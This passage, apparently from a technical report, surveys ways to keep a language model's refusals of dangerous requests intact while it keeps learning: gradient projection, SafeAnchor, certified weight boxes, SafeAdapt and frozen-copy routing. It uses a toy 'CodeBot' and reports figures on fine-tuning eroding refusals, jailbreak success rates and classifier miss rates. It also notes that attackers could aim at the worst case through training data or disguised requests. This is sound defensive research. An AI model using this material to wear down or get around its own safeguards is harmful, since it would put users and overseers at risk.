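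Each token of each dangerous prompt adds another list of numbers. In a layer that receives 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent lists rule out every change to the weights, and a hundred prompts of 50 tokens supply 5,000 lists. Large models therefore need an approximation. Cosentino proves, under an assumption about the curvature of the loss, that any approximation allows at least a certain amount of damage in the worst case. Let ε be the largest first-order change in the old outputs that an allowed update of length 1 can cause. For some small length ρ, at least one allowed update raises the old loss by at least about c × ρ² × ε², where c is a positive constant. Ordinary training may never take that step, but an attacker who supplies the training data could aim for it.

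### How protected outputs use up directions

Each protected output removes up to one direction in which the model can learn. Suppose the developer of the two-weight CodeBot adds the disguised request (1, 0.8) to the list. Its gradient and that of (1, 0) together span the whole plane, so the projection reduces the update from (4, 4) to (0, 0). CodeBot's responses to both dangerous requests now stay fixed, but it can never learn to answer the antivirus question.

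This is partly due to the chosen invariant. Projection holds the malware requests' refusal scores at exactly 2 and 2.8, although CodeBot only has to keep them above 0. Weights of (5, −6) would answer the antivirus question with a score of −1 and still refuse the two malware requests, with scores of 5 and 0.2. A method that let the refusal scores change as long as they stayed above 0 could in principle find such weights.

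A language model has far more weights than a small classifier, but also far more outputs. If a developer protected the score of every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 at each of the 40 positions in a refusal, each refusal would add four million protected outputs, and 250 refusals could use up every direction in which a model with a billion weights can change. Farajtabar and colleagues avoided this problem in their classifiers by protecting only the score of the correct label. For a language model, the equivalent is to protect a single number per prompt, such as the log-probability of the whole refusal.

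Storing gradients becomes a problem long before the directions run out. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that memory and computation grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. At two bytes per weight, one gradient of a seven-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, and 10,000 of them would take 140 terabytes.

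Overlap can matter more than the number of directions. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), projection works poorly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially, as the antivirus question and the disguised malware request do. If the developer protects only the disguised request, the projection removes almost 99% of the squared length of the correction. The remainder still points in a useful direction, but CodeBot has to move its weights to (18, −19) to learn the answer. With two linear weights, the protected response can stay fixed over that distance. In a real network, a guarantee based on slopes at the starting point would be very unreliable after such a large change.

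### SafeAnchor

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) combine projection with several other protections and test the combination over a series of updates, which few other experiments on refusals do. They adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 training examples for each. They trained the model with LoRA, so the method only had to protect directions within the small set of added weights.

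SafeAnchor finds those directions using 500 examples, including both harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. It computes the gradient of the log-probability of each correct response and uses these gradients to build a Fisher matrix for each layer. Unlike EWC, which keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, SafeAnchor also uses the relations between weights within a layer. It then selects the perpendicular directions along which the responses are most sensitive, keeping enough to cover 90% of the total sensitivity. This took only about eight directions per layer.

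During training, SafeAnchor removes these directions from the gradient of the new task. Strict removal can slow learning, so SafeAnchor keeps part of the component in layers where the responses are less sensitive. It also adds a KL penalty on the 500 examples. It doesn't project the gradient of this penalty, because the penalty is meant to move the weights back along the protected directions. After each domain, SafeAnchor measures the model's refusal rate on 200 other harmful prompts. If the rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, it runs 200 steps of repair training on a mixture of safety examples and the new data. Finally, it recomputes the sensitive directions and merges them with the old ones.

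The safety score in the table is the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for avoiding social bias. The domain score averages performance on medicine, law and programming.

| Method | Safety score | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad, another projection method | 67.4 | 59.2 |
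| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor kept most of the safety score and lost only 1.3 points of domain performance, but the comparison leaves out DER, which had the best overall balance in Alssum and colleagues' tests. The safety score also averages three measures, so it could hide a larger fall in refusals. If truthfulness and bias had stayed the same, a drop of 6.2 points would mean that the refusal rate had fallen by 18.6 points. The repair threshold doesn't rule this out, because Guo, Wu and Yiu calculate it from the combined score of 91.4, although the probe measures only refusals.

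Most of the benefit came from projection. Strict projection alone raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but cut the domain score to 58.3. Relaxing the projection raised safety to 82.4 and the domain score to 60.8. The safety gain is surprising, because relaxed projection lets the weights move more in the directions that supposedly control safety. Perhaps strict projection made the weights move further in the remaining directions to learn the same material, as in the move to (18, −19). The KL penalty then added 1.3 points, and the monitoring and repair added 1.5.

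The safety score still fell with every domain, from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1 and 85.2. When Guo, Wu and Yiu added finance and science, it fell to 83.4 and 81.6, while the unprotected model's score fell to 24.9. A loss of about two points per domain is much smaller than the unprotected model's, but it shows no sign of levelling off, and an invariant would require no loss. After the first three domains, the model also refused only 78.4% of harmful requests when the researchers appended text optimised to break refusals. With SafeGrad, the figure was 54.6% under the same attack.

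Some of the drift may come from the method's design. The KL penalty compares the model with the version saved before training on the current domain, not with the released model, so each small loss becomes part of the next reference. The researchers also trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. They seem to have projected the gradients before this rescaling, which can undo the projection. If the protected direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (3, −3), halving the second entry gives (3, −1.5), which again has a component along (1, 1).

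The 90% cutoff may also be a weakness. SafeAnchor selects directions by their average importance over the 500 examples. If only five of those examples concern biological weapons and their refusals depend on a separate direction, that direction might account for about 1% of the total importance, and SafeAnchor could discard it.

### Do safety directions exist?

SafeAnchor's designers take the small number of sensitive directions as evidence that safety occupies a low-dimensional subspace, a limited set of directions that a developer can exclude from updates. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one.

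They started from the difference between a model's weights before and after its alignment training, and ranked the directions that contributed most to this difference. If those directions belonged to safety, removing them from a later weight change should remove harmful learning and spare the rest. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on data that were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful, and then removed some of the directions from the resulting change. A language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. The results for Llama-2-7B, with half of the directions removed, were:

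| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20% | 1.74 |
| After fine-tuning | 30% | 3.08 |
| Top alignment directions removed | 25% | 2.15 |
| Random directions removed | 25–26% | 2.09–2.15 |

Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness no more than removing random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of different weight changes. Those from harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with those from fine-tuning on mathematics, even though harmful fine-tuning undoes the behaviour that alignment training produces. The models' internal activations on two sets of harmful prompts were also not consistently more similar to each other than to their activations on mathematics problems.

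The researchers conclude that the top alignment directions strongly affect learning of every kind, but in Llama-2-7B they seem to have affected harmful learning more. When the researchers kept only the top half of these directions in a purely harmful weight change, harmfulness was 2.61, compared with 2.09 to 2.15 for a random half. After training on mathematics, the same choice changed accuracy by only about one point.

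The findings count most against methods that take their protected directions from weight differences. Safe LoRA, one such method, did badly in Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, where attack success rates were 24.4% on mathematics, 72.4% on film reviews and 35.5% on programming.

Projection based on output gradients needs a weaker assumption. The probability of a refusal has a gradient in any neural network, and removing the update's component along that gradient protects the refusal to first order, even if the same direction is also useful for arithmetic. When safety and ordinary learning share directions, the projection slows learning but still protects the refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a particular model, but doubt that these directions are specific to safety or stay the same when the model learns something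 else.

SafeAnchor's measurements address both doubts. The sensitive directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between the original model and the one trained on all three domains, compared with 0.006 for random directions. They had turned by about 35 degrees, which is a large change but left them recognisable. When Guo, Wu and Yiu stopped updating them, the final safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. The directions weren't reserved for safety either. Training on code disturbed them most and led to two of the three repairs in five complete runs, which is a problem for CodeBot because its main job is to learn about code.

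### Changing the coordinates

If safety is spread over many weights, a developer might be able to describe the same weights in a way that concentrates it. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*.

For example, suppose the developer of the two-weight CodeBot wants to protect the openly hostile request (1, −1), whose score is w₁ − w₂. Both weights affect this score equally, so freezing the important weights would freeze the whole model. But the developer can also describe the model by the difference w₁ − w₂ and the sum w₁ + w₂. The hostile request's score depends only on the difference, and the antivirus question's score depends only on the sum. If the developer freezes the difference, updates to the sum can fully correct the antivirus question's score while the hostile request still scores 1.

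Kim and colleagues choose the new coordinates for each layer from its activations on harmful requests paired with refusals. They rewrite the layer's weights in these coordinates, measure how strongly the safety loss depends on each of the resulting numbers, and freeze the top 10%. The remaining 90% learn the new task. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics and attacked it with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals:

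| Method | Average attack success rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important weights frozen, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Important weights frozen, new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing. The change of coordinates lowered the attack success rate by a further 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. It helped much more in a separate experiment on a version of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had safety-tuned themselves. Freezing 10% of the weights gave an attack success rate of 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones. Freezing half of the weights in the original coordinates still gave 18.4%.

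The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the protected model refused all the plain requests but complied with 18% of the jailbreaks that used persuasion. Each model also learned only one new task, so the experiments don't show whether coordinates chosen at release would still separate safety from learning after many updates.

These results are compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings. A change of coordinates only relabels the same space, so it couldn't create a set of directions specific to safety if none existed. But Ponkshe and colleagues tested only some of the possible sets, and even a partial separation between safety and other behaviour can be useful to a developer. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that activations on dangerous requests are more useful for finding that separation than individual weights are.

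*RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the model's hidden states instead of its weights. It looks for a small set of directions in those states and tries to preserve the region that leads to refusal. After fine-tuning, it measures harmful requests against the original region and also re-estimates the region from the fine-tuned model. Together, these measurements show whether harmful requests have drifted out of a region that still produces refusals or the region itself has moved. If the region has moved, keeping requests inside the old one would no longer make the model refuse.

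## Certifying a region of weights before learning begins

Gradient projection constrains the direction of each step, but small errors still add up over many steps. A developer can instead look for a region of weight settings that all meet the safety requirement, prove that they do before learning begins, and keep every later update inside the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set of weight settings that includes the current one, each with an average failure score of at most δ on the protected inputs, where δ is the limit in their definition of a δ-safe update.

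In the experiments, the region is a box, so each weight has its own lowest and highest allowed value. After every training step, the developer clips the weights to these limits. If a weight may range from 0.6 to 3.4 and a step takes it to 0, it goes back to 0.6. Clipping works with any training method and any data, including data from an attacker, because the proof covers every point in the box. The developer also doesn't have to retest the protected behaviour after each update.

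Testing a model's current responses isn't enough to predict how the next update will change them, so Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update. A box constrains the weights and the update rule. In the earlier example of two CodeBots with identical responses, a step on harmless data moved version B's weight q from 0.5 to −0.3, which made it comply with the malware request. Any safe box around version B keeps q above 0, so clipping the weights to the box would have preserved the refusal.

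### A box for the two-weight CodeBot

Suppose the dangerous set contains the plain malware request (1, 0) and the disguised one (1, 0.8), the pair that left gradient projection with no direction in which to learn. The developer builds a symmetric box around the released weights (2, 1), in which w₁ can move by up to a₁ either way and w₂ by up to a₂. Both requests get their lowest scores at the corner where both weights are smallest:

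plain request: 2 − a₁

disguised request: 2.8 − a₁ − 0.8a₂

CodeBot therefore refuses both requests for all weights in the box if the half-widths a₁ and a₂ satisfy a₁ < 2 and a₁ + 0.8a₂ < 2.8. Setting a₁ = 1.4 and a₂ = 1.7 meets these conditions and gives nearly the largest possible area. The user's correction to the antivirus question (1, 1) would take the weights to (0, −1), which is outside the box, so clipping moves them to (0.6, −0.7).

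| Weights | Plain request | Disguised request | Antivirus question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), at release | 2, refuses | 2.8, refuses | 3, refuses |
| (0, −1), after the plain step | 0, complies | −0.8, complies | −1, answers |
| (0.6, −0.7), after clipping | 0.6, refuses | 0.04, refuses | −0.1, answers |
| (5, −6), outside the box | 5, refuses | 0.2, refuses | −1, answers |

Unlike projection, the box lets the refusal scores fall as long as they stay above 0, so CodeBot can learn to answer the antivirus question.

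It can't reach the lesson's target score of −1, though. The lowest score the antivirus question can get inside a box is 3 − a₁ − a₂. Holding w₁ at 2 and letting w₂ fall by almost 3.5 lowers the score the most, but it still stays above −0.5. A search for the largest box would not choose that box anyway, because it is a line with no area.

The weights (5, −6) meet every demand, but no safe box, even a lopsided one, contains both them and (2, 1). Any box containing both points would also include (2, −6), where the disguised request scores −2.8 and CodeBot complies. The full set of safe weights is a wedge with a slanted edge, which a box can't match because its sides are parallel to the axes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' framework also allows zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides, which could fit the wedge better but need more computation.

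### Interval bound propagation

With two weights, the developer can find the worst corner by hand. A box in a million dimensions has more corners than any computer could check, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a weight lies within r of m and the number it multiplies lies within s of c. Their product then lies in the range

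m × c ± (|m| × s + r × |c| + r × s)

If the input is 1 and the first weight is 2 ± 0.2, the result is 2 ± 0.2. Multiplying that by a second weight of 1 ± 0.1 gives 2 ± 0.42, or 1.58 to 2.42. The smallest possible product is 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62, so the computed lower limit is slightly too low. Errors of this kind don't invalidate the guarantee, because the computed range always contains the true one.

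A network layer adds up many such products and passes each sum through an activation function. If that function never decreases, applying it to the two ends of the sum's range gives the ends of the output's range. Many current language models use activation functions that dip slightly before they rise, and these need a modified rule.

At the end of the network, the program takes the lowest possible score for the right answer and the highest possible score for every other answer. If the right answer's score is still the highest, the network gives that answer at every weight setting in the box. A refusal is certified if its lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score for complying. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

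Interval arithmetic loses information when two numbers depend on the same source. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each of which lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these, the result is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic treats the two numbers as independent and returns −4 to 4. Because of extra width like this, a refusal might fail the check even if it is safe throughout the box.

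The bound is also conservative because the program finds the worst case for each dangerous input separately and then averages the results. One input may fail only at one corner of the box and another only at the opposite corner. The bound counts both failures, even though no single setting of the weights would produce both.

### Searching for a large box

To leave as much room for learning as possible, the developer looks for the largest box that passes. The search maximises

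size of the box + λ × (δ − bound on average failure)

The program adjusts λ, the penalty on failure, as it searches. While the bound exceeds δ, λ rises until the program shrinks the box. When the bound is comfortably below δ, λ falls toward zero and the box grows. This is called a primal-dual method because the program alternates between improving the box and adjusting the penalty. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so the search uses the probability of the right answer instead. The search can also stop at a box that slightly violates the limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore compute the bound on actual accuracy afterwards, and only that figure counts as the certificate.

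A box's size was a poor guide to how much learning it allowed. In one run the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that allowed the best learning on the next task had appeared early. Later growth seemed mostly to widen the range for weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task still had almost no room to change. The researchers therefore saved boxes throughout the search. During training, they clip the weights into the saved box that requires the smallest move or gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

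Having a few examples of what the model will learn next helps much more. In one test, a digit classifier had to learn a second pair of digits. With an ordinary certified box, it reached only 20% accuracy on the new pair. Using sample data from the new task to choose which weights to leave free, and freezing the other 82.5%, raised accuracy to 73%. Without the sample data, the same approach never got above 39%. These figures are averages over 15 runs that varied a lot. CodeBot's developer could use recent corrections from users as the sample data. If an attacker had planted some of them, the box might leave less room for useful learning, but the certificate would still hold.

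When a model must keep performing well on several tasks, the developer can compute a box for each task and use their overlap. If one box allows a weight to range from 1 to 3 and another from 2.5 to 4, the overlap allows 2.5 to 3. The overlap gets narrower with each task, eventually leaving the weights little room to change. A fixed set of dangerous requests is simpler because one box computed at release covers any number of updates, though every update must keep CodeBot's weights inside that box.

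A developer who keeps the old examples can move the box instead. When a model fails to reach a target accuracy on the new task, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use stored examples from all the earlier tasks to compute a new box around the current weights. Even then, ordinary training wouldn't get the two-weight CodeBot to (5, −6). A chain of safe boxes does lead there, but following it requires raising w₁, and gradient steps on the antivirus correction always lower w₁.

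### From stored examples to new ones

Interval bounds prove something about the dangerous requests on the developer's list. To extend the guarantee to other requests from the same source, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For failure scores between 0 and 1 and N independently drawn examples, with confidence 1 − β,

true average failure ≤ measured average + √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

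With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, β is 0.01 and the margin is 0.048. A developer promising at most 5% failures can therefore accept a failed interval check on at most two of the 1,000 examples. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take 2.3 million examples. If all 1,000 examples pass, a calculation specific to that case gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's, about 0.46%. That limit would still allow CodeBot to comply with one malware request in 217.

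The developer needs fresh examples for this step. The search has adjusted the box until it passes on the examples it was given, so a good result on those examples is little evidence about others. In the two-weight case, a box fitted only to the plain malware request could allow any value of w₂ and still pass perfectly. A fresh sample containing the disguised request would expose the problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out examples in their text, but their published algorithm runs the box search on the model's training dataset and includes no separate certification set. A developer who followed the algorithm literally would get a valid proof about the stored examples but no valid margin for new ones.

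Once the box is fixed, a single fresh sample covers every later update, because the measured failure is the worst over the whole box. If the box moves, that sample can't be reused, because the new weights and limits depend on the old examples. A developer who plans to move the box 100 times needs a new sample each time and must divide the permitted 1% chance of error among the 100 certificates. With 1,000 examples per sample, the margin rises to 0.068. The stored-example version of the algorithm draws only 200 examples per task, which would give a margin of 0.107 even for one certificate.

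*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) sets a similar condition for a different kind of certificate, for language models that judge other models' output. The underlying model must be fixed independently of the certification sample, and the system prompt, sampling settings and source of prompts must stay the same after release. The prompts may include jailbreaks and long conversations. Like the bound for retention constraints, the guarantee doesn't cover requests unlike the sampled ones.

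### Experiments on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested certified boxes on four kinds of data. Only in the smallest case did the box cover the whole network:

| Data | What learned inside the box | What stayed frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The whole network, with two small convolutional layers and a final layer | Nothing |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | The classifier at the end | The rest of an 18-layer image network |
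| Hate speech | One linear layer | A language-model embedding |
| Sentiment in several languages | One linear layer | A language-model embedding |

The digit network learned five pairs of digits in turn. When it had to choose among all the digits seen so far, the certified method did about as well as EWC and learning without forgetting, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy after any later training. With 15,000 stored examples, the certified method did better than A-GEM. When the network only had to tell odd digits from even ones, the certified method's average accuracy was again similar to that of the other methods, and it retained the first pair better.

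The results on photographs were similar. The certified method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives at telling animals from vehicles, although its guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved. A worst-case limit is usually well below measured results because ordinary training rarely reaches the worst point in the box.

The hate-speech experiment tests the behavior most like a refusal. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, and a linear layer uses them to decide whether the text is hateful. The researchers trained this layer on one collection of comments, certified a box of weights for it, and then trained it on each of five other collections. They repeated this with five embedding models from companies including OpenAI and Alibaba. The certificates often guaranteed substantial accuracy on the original comments. Accuracy on the new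 collections sometimes fell slightly and sometimes matched or exceeded that of an EWC baseline. The sentiment experiment, which began with English reviews and moved on to other languages, gave similar results.

In these two experiments, the language model never changed. OpenAI's embedding model outputs 3,072 numbers, so a two-class linear layer on top has about 6,000 weights. The setting also suits interval bounds unusually well, because with a single layer and a fixed input, the limits on each score are exact and avoid the looseness that builds up between layers. The results show that a company could certify a small filter that keeps learning, but not that the method would work for the model behind the filter.

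The extra computation was modest at this size. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds for the box search, compared with 16 seconds for plain training. InterContiNet, a 2022 method that starts with a large box and shrinks it, took 70 seconds and was hard to tune. Its published settings for one learning rate range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. *InTAct* (2025) limits how far the activations inside the network can move on old inputs, instead of limiting the weights.

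### SafeAdapt

Anisimov and colleagues adapted certified boxes to programs that choose actions in a game. Their method, SafeAdapt (April 2026), has no sampling margin because it lists every dangerous situation. A program applies their rule for unsafe moves to the whole board and records the safe actions for every safety-critical state (one with at least one unsafe action). A comparable rule for text would be far harder to write.

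The box search needs a smooth measure of safety, and SafeAdapt uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability is above

k / (1 + k)

then the most probable action is safe. The proof is short. The k safe actions have an average probability above 1/(1 + k), so at least one of them must be above it too. All the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + k), so none of them can be the most probable.

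With three safe moves out of four, the threshold is 75%. A lower total doesn't guarantee a safe choice. Anisimov and colleagues give the example of a policy that assigns probabilities of 45% and 15% to two safe actions and 40% to an unsafe one, and so chooses a safe action. If the probabilities change to 38%, 23% and 39%, the safe total rises from 60% to 61%, but the policy now chooses the unsafe action. Raising the total could therefore make a policy less safe if the total stayed below the threshold, which is two thirds in this example.

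The condition is also stricter than necessary. A policy that gives its only safe action 25% and each of four unsafe ones 18.75% chooses the safe action but fails the 50% threshold. Sharpening the probabilities before the check can partly compensate, because it raises the top action's share without changing which action ranks first. The threshold rises with the number of safe actions. For a language model with 99,999 acceptable next tokens and one forbidden one, it would be 99.999%.

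Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. The theorem is that if interval bounds prove that every policy in the box gives safe actions a total probability above M/(1 + M) in every critical state, then every such policy chooses a safe action in those states. Clipping after each step keeps the policy in the box, so it stays safe during training as well as at the end.

The theorem assumes that every critical state has a safe action and that the program always takes its most probable action. It also requires finitely many states and actions, and an original policy that already passes the threshold. Anisimov and colleagues first trained their policies further on the listed safe actions, because an unsafe policy can't have a safe box around it. CodeBot's developer would likewise have to correct any wrong responses to the listed requests before certification.

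The guarantee covers only the old arrangement of holes, so a player can still fall into new holes while learning a new arrangement. In Frozen Lake, the network's input also includes a label for the current arrangement, which makes it easier to learn new behaviour without disturbing the old. CodeBot would have no such label to separate dangerous requests from the lessons it is meant to learn.

After learning a second four-by-four board, the policies had these average results over ten runs:

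| Method | Safe choices in old critical states | Safe walks on the old board | Success on the new board |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| EWC penalty | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty halved the share of unsafe choices, but four in ten walks still ended badly. SafeAdapt prevented all of them. The researchers then used a different layout at three sizes:

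| Board | Safe choices, no protection | Safe choices, EWC | Safe choices, SafeAdapt | SafeAdapt's success on the new board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The other methods completed the new board every time at all three sizes. The drop to 0.88 could be an early sign that the box gets too tight for larger problems, but it seems to rest on a single failure. The average and its spread match seven successes in eight runs, although the researchers say they used ten. They also kept the network the same size on every board, and a larger one might have done better. SafeAdapt also got worse on the old six-by-six board, where it reached the goal in only 80% of runs, because the certificate guarantees that the player avoids the holes but not that it reaches the goal.

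### How far certificates scale

The Frozen Lake network has two hidden layers of 64 units, with fewer than 6,000 weights for the four-by-four board. Language models have billions of weights, spread over dozens of layers. In a chain of 80 multiplications, letting each weight vary by up to 1% allows the output to range from 45% to 222% of its original value. This is the true range, and the bounds computed by interval arithmetic may be wider.

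Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how fast the limits can loosen as layers are added. They compared CROWN, which tracks how numbers in different layers depend on each other, with a version that uses plain intervals for some intermediate steps. Their networks recognised handwritten digits, and the inputs were uncertain while the weights were fixed. With two layers, the limits from the two methods agreed almost exactly. The interval version's lower limit was worse by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six, which made it too loose to show which digit had the highest score.

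Wider layers also shrink the region that can be certified. Suppose the last layer of a language model receives 4,096 numbers, each with a size of about 1, and every weight in that layer can move by up to r. In the worst case, all the changes push a token's score the same way and move it by 4,096r. If the first token of a refusal scores 4 points higher than the runner-up and the two scores can move in opposite directions, r has to stay below about 0.0005. Changes with random signs would typically move a score by only 64r, so most of the updates that this limit rules out would have been harmless.

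Uncertainty in the early layers passes through all the later ones, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the search to give early layers very narrow ranges and later layers wider ones. In a deep enough network, the early layers would effectively freeze, and nearly all learning would happen near the output. CodeBot might still be able to learn a team's naming conventions that way, but learning a new programming concept would probably be harder if it required changing how the early layers represent code.

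Tighter methods exist but need more time or memory. Deciding exactly whether a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero) meets a requirement is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long. CROWN avoids this by approximating, but it needs a lot of memory. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin applied it to a network with a single very wide hidden layer, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes, it needed almost 27 gigabytes. They split the work between two processors, which reduced the memory needed on each but didn't tighten the bounds.

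A nominally tighter method doesn't always certify more. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compared a CROWN-type method with plain intervals on text classifiers that read one word after another. On two versions of a model called Mamba, the CROWN-type method certified 9% of cases, while plain intervals certified 46% and 51%. These models had been built with interval bounds in mind, which suggests that developers who want certificates may have to plan for them from the start of training.

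The number of possible prompts is a separate obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that this number grows exponentially with prompt length, so nobody can check every prompt one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. A certificate for a language model therefore has to cover either a sample of prompts, with the margins described above, or a set structured so that a program can analyse it as a whole. SafeAdapt could list every dangerous state only because its boards had at most 64 squares.

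The largest certificates for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cover small changes to the input while the weights stay fixed. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified which earlier words parts of a model attend to. They did this for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, and partly for its 355-million-weight version. On the larger model, they certified 41.1% of the cases they checked, although a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The allowed changes were only around 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, in a calibration on a smaller model. For results that span several layers, the method relies partly on sampled estimates with a safety factor, which is weaker than a complete proof.

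Certificates based on random sampling can handle larger models. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the responses. The paper bounds the chance that a jailbreak survives when at least a given number of its characters change. But this guarantee also concerns changes to the prompt, and would have to be re-established after every weight update. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (July 2026) reported that methods for exact or tight certificates "have not scaled to billion-parameter models". As of early December 2026, nobody has published a certified region of weights for a whole frontier language model.

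The problem would be easier if refusals depended on a small, known group of weights. A developer could then freeze those weights and let the others change without needing a box. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding such a group. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and measured how much the resulting groups overlapped, with 1 meaning that all ten were identical. For most models and methods the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72, and in one case it was 0.01. They could not reproduce the method that looks for whole safety layers. When they excluded weights that also mattered for harmless requests, the overlap fell further, in one case from 0.62 to 0.16. A developer who froze the weights found with one set of harmful requests would therefore leave unfrozen many of the weights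 found with another.

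## Frozen components, tests of each update, and rollback

The methods so far change how a model learns. A developer can also protect the responses without changing the training, by keeping an unchanged copy of the model to handle dangerous requests, testing each new version before its release, and keeping a way to undo a bad update. None of these safeguards requires a proof about billions of weights, so developers can use them on models of any size.

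### Sending dangerous requests to a frozen copy

CodeBot's weights at release, w₀, already refuse requests for malware. The developer can keep a copy with those weights next to the copy that learns and place a detector in front of both. Let c(x) be 1 if the detector flags request x as dangerous and 0 if it doesn't. After t updates, the combined system responds with

f(x, w₀) if c(x) = 1

f(x, wₜ) if c(x) = 0

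The response to a flagged request doesn't depend on wₜ, so no update can change it. If the developer also freezes the detector, this satisfies even the strictest invariant, identical outputs. All errors then come from the detector, because a dangerous request that it misses goes to a copy with no protection.

In the two-weight example, suppose the detector flags every malware request whose defensive purpose, x₂, is below 0.9. The learning copy takes the ordinary gradient step on the antivirus correction, which moves its weights from (2, 1) to (0, −1).

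| Request | Detector | Weights used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain malware request (1, 0) | Flags it | (2, 1) | 2, refuses |
| Disguised malware request (1, 0.8) | Flags it | (2, 1) | 2.8, refuses |
| Better disguised request (1, 0.95) | Misses it | (0, −1) | −0.95, complies |
| Antivirus question (1, 1) | Lets it through | (0, −1) | −1, answers |

CodeBot learns the whole lesson and keeps both flagged refusals, which it did not do with either projection or a certified box. But it no longer refuses the better disguised request, which the released model would have refused.

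*HyperSafe* (2026) gives some realistic figures for the two parts of such a system. Fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%, and Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier, missed 6.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. If the frozen copy complies with 1% of dangerous requests, the learning copy with 31%, and the detector misses 6.5%, the combined system complies with

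0.065 × 31% + 0.935 × 1% ≈ 3%

Even if the learning copy complied with everything, the total would reach only 7.4%. This limit holds after any number of updates, but only if the classifier misses a fixed share of requests. Attackers will look for more requests that it misses, and it missed 53.6% of the prompts in another benchmark.

False alarms do less harm with a frozen copy than with a detector that just refuses. If the detector flags a harmless question, the user still gets an answer from the January version of CodeBot, though it may be out of date. But if the detector flags the antivirus question, CodeBot will always refuse it, because the January version does.

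Keeping the detector fixed rules out some convenient designs. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) trains a small classifier on the internal states that a language model computes while reading a prompt. If the classifier flags the prompt, the system refuses. Otherwise the model writes its answer from those same states, so the detector adds little computation. But if the model keeps learning, its internal states move and the same classifier can give different results. Cao and colleagues saw this happen just before the answer in models that had lost refusals. The classifier should therefore read the frozen copy's states, which means running that copy on every request.

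Two full copies also take up twice the memory. *SafeRI* (2026) offers a cheaper construction, a LoRA adapter with a switch:

weights in use = original weights + g × adapter

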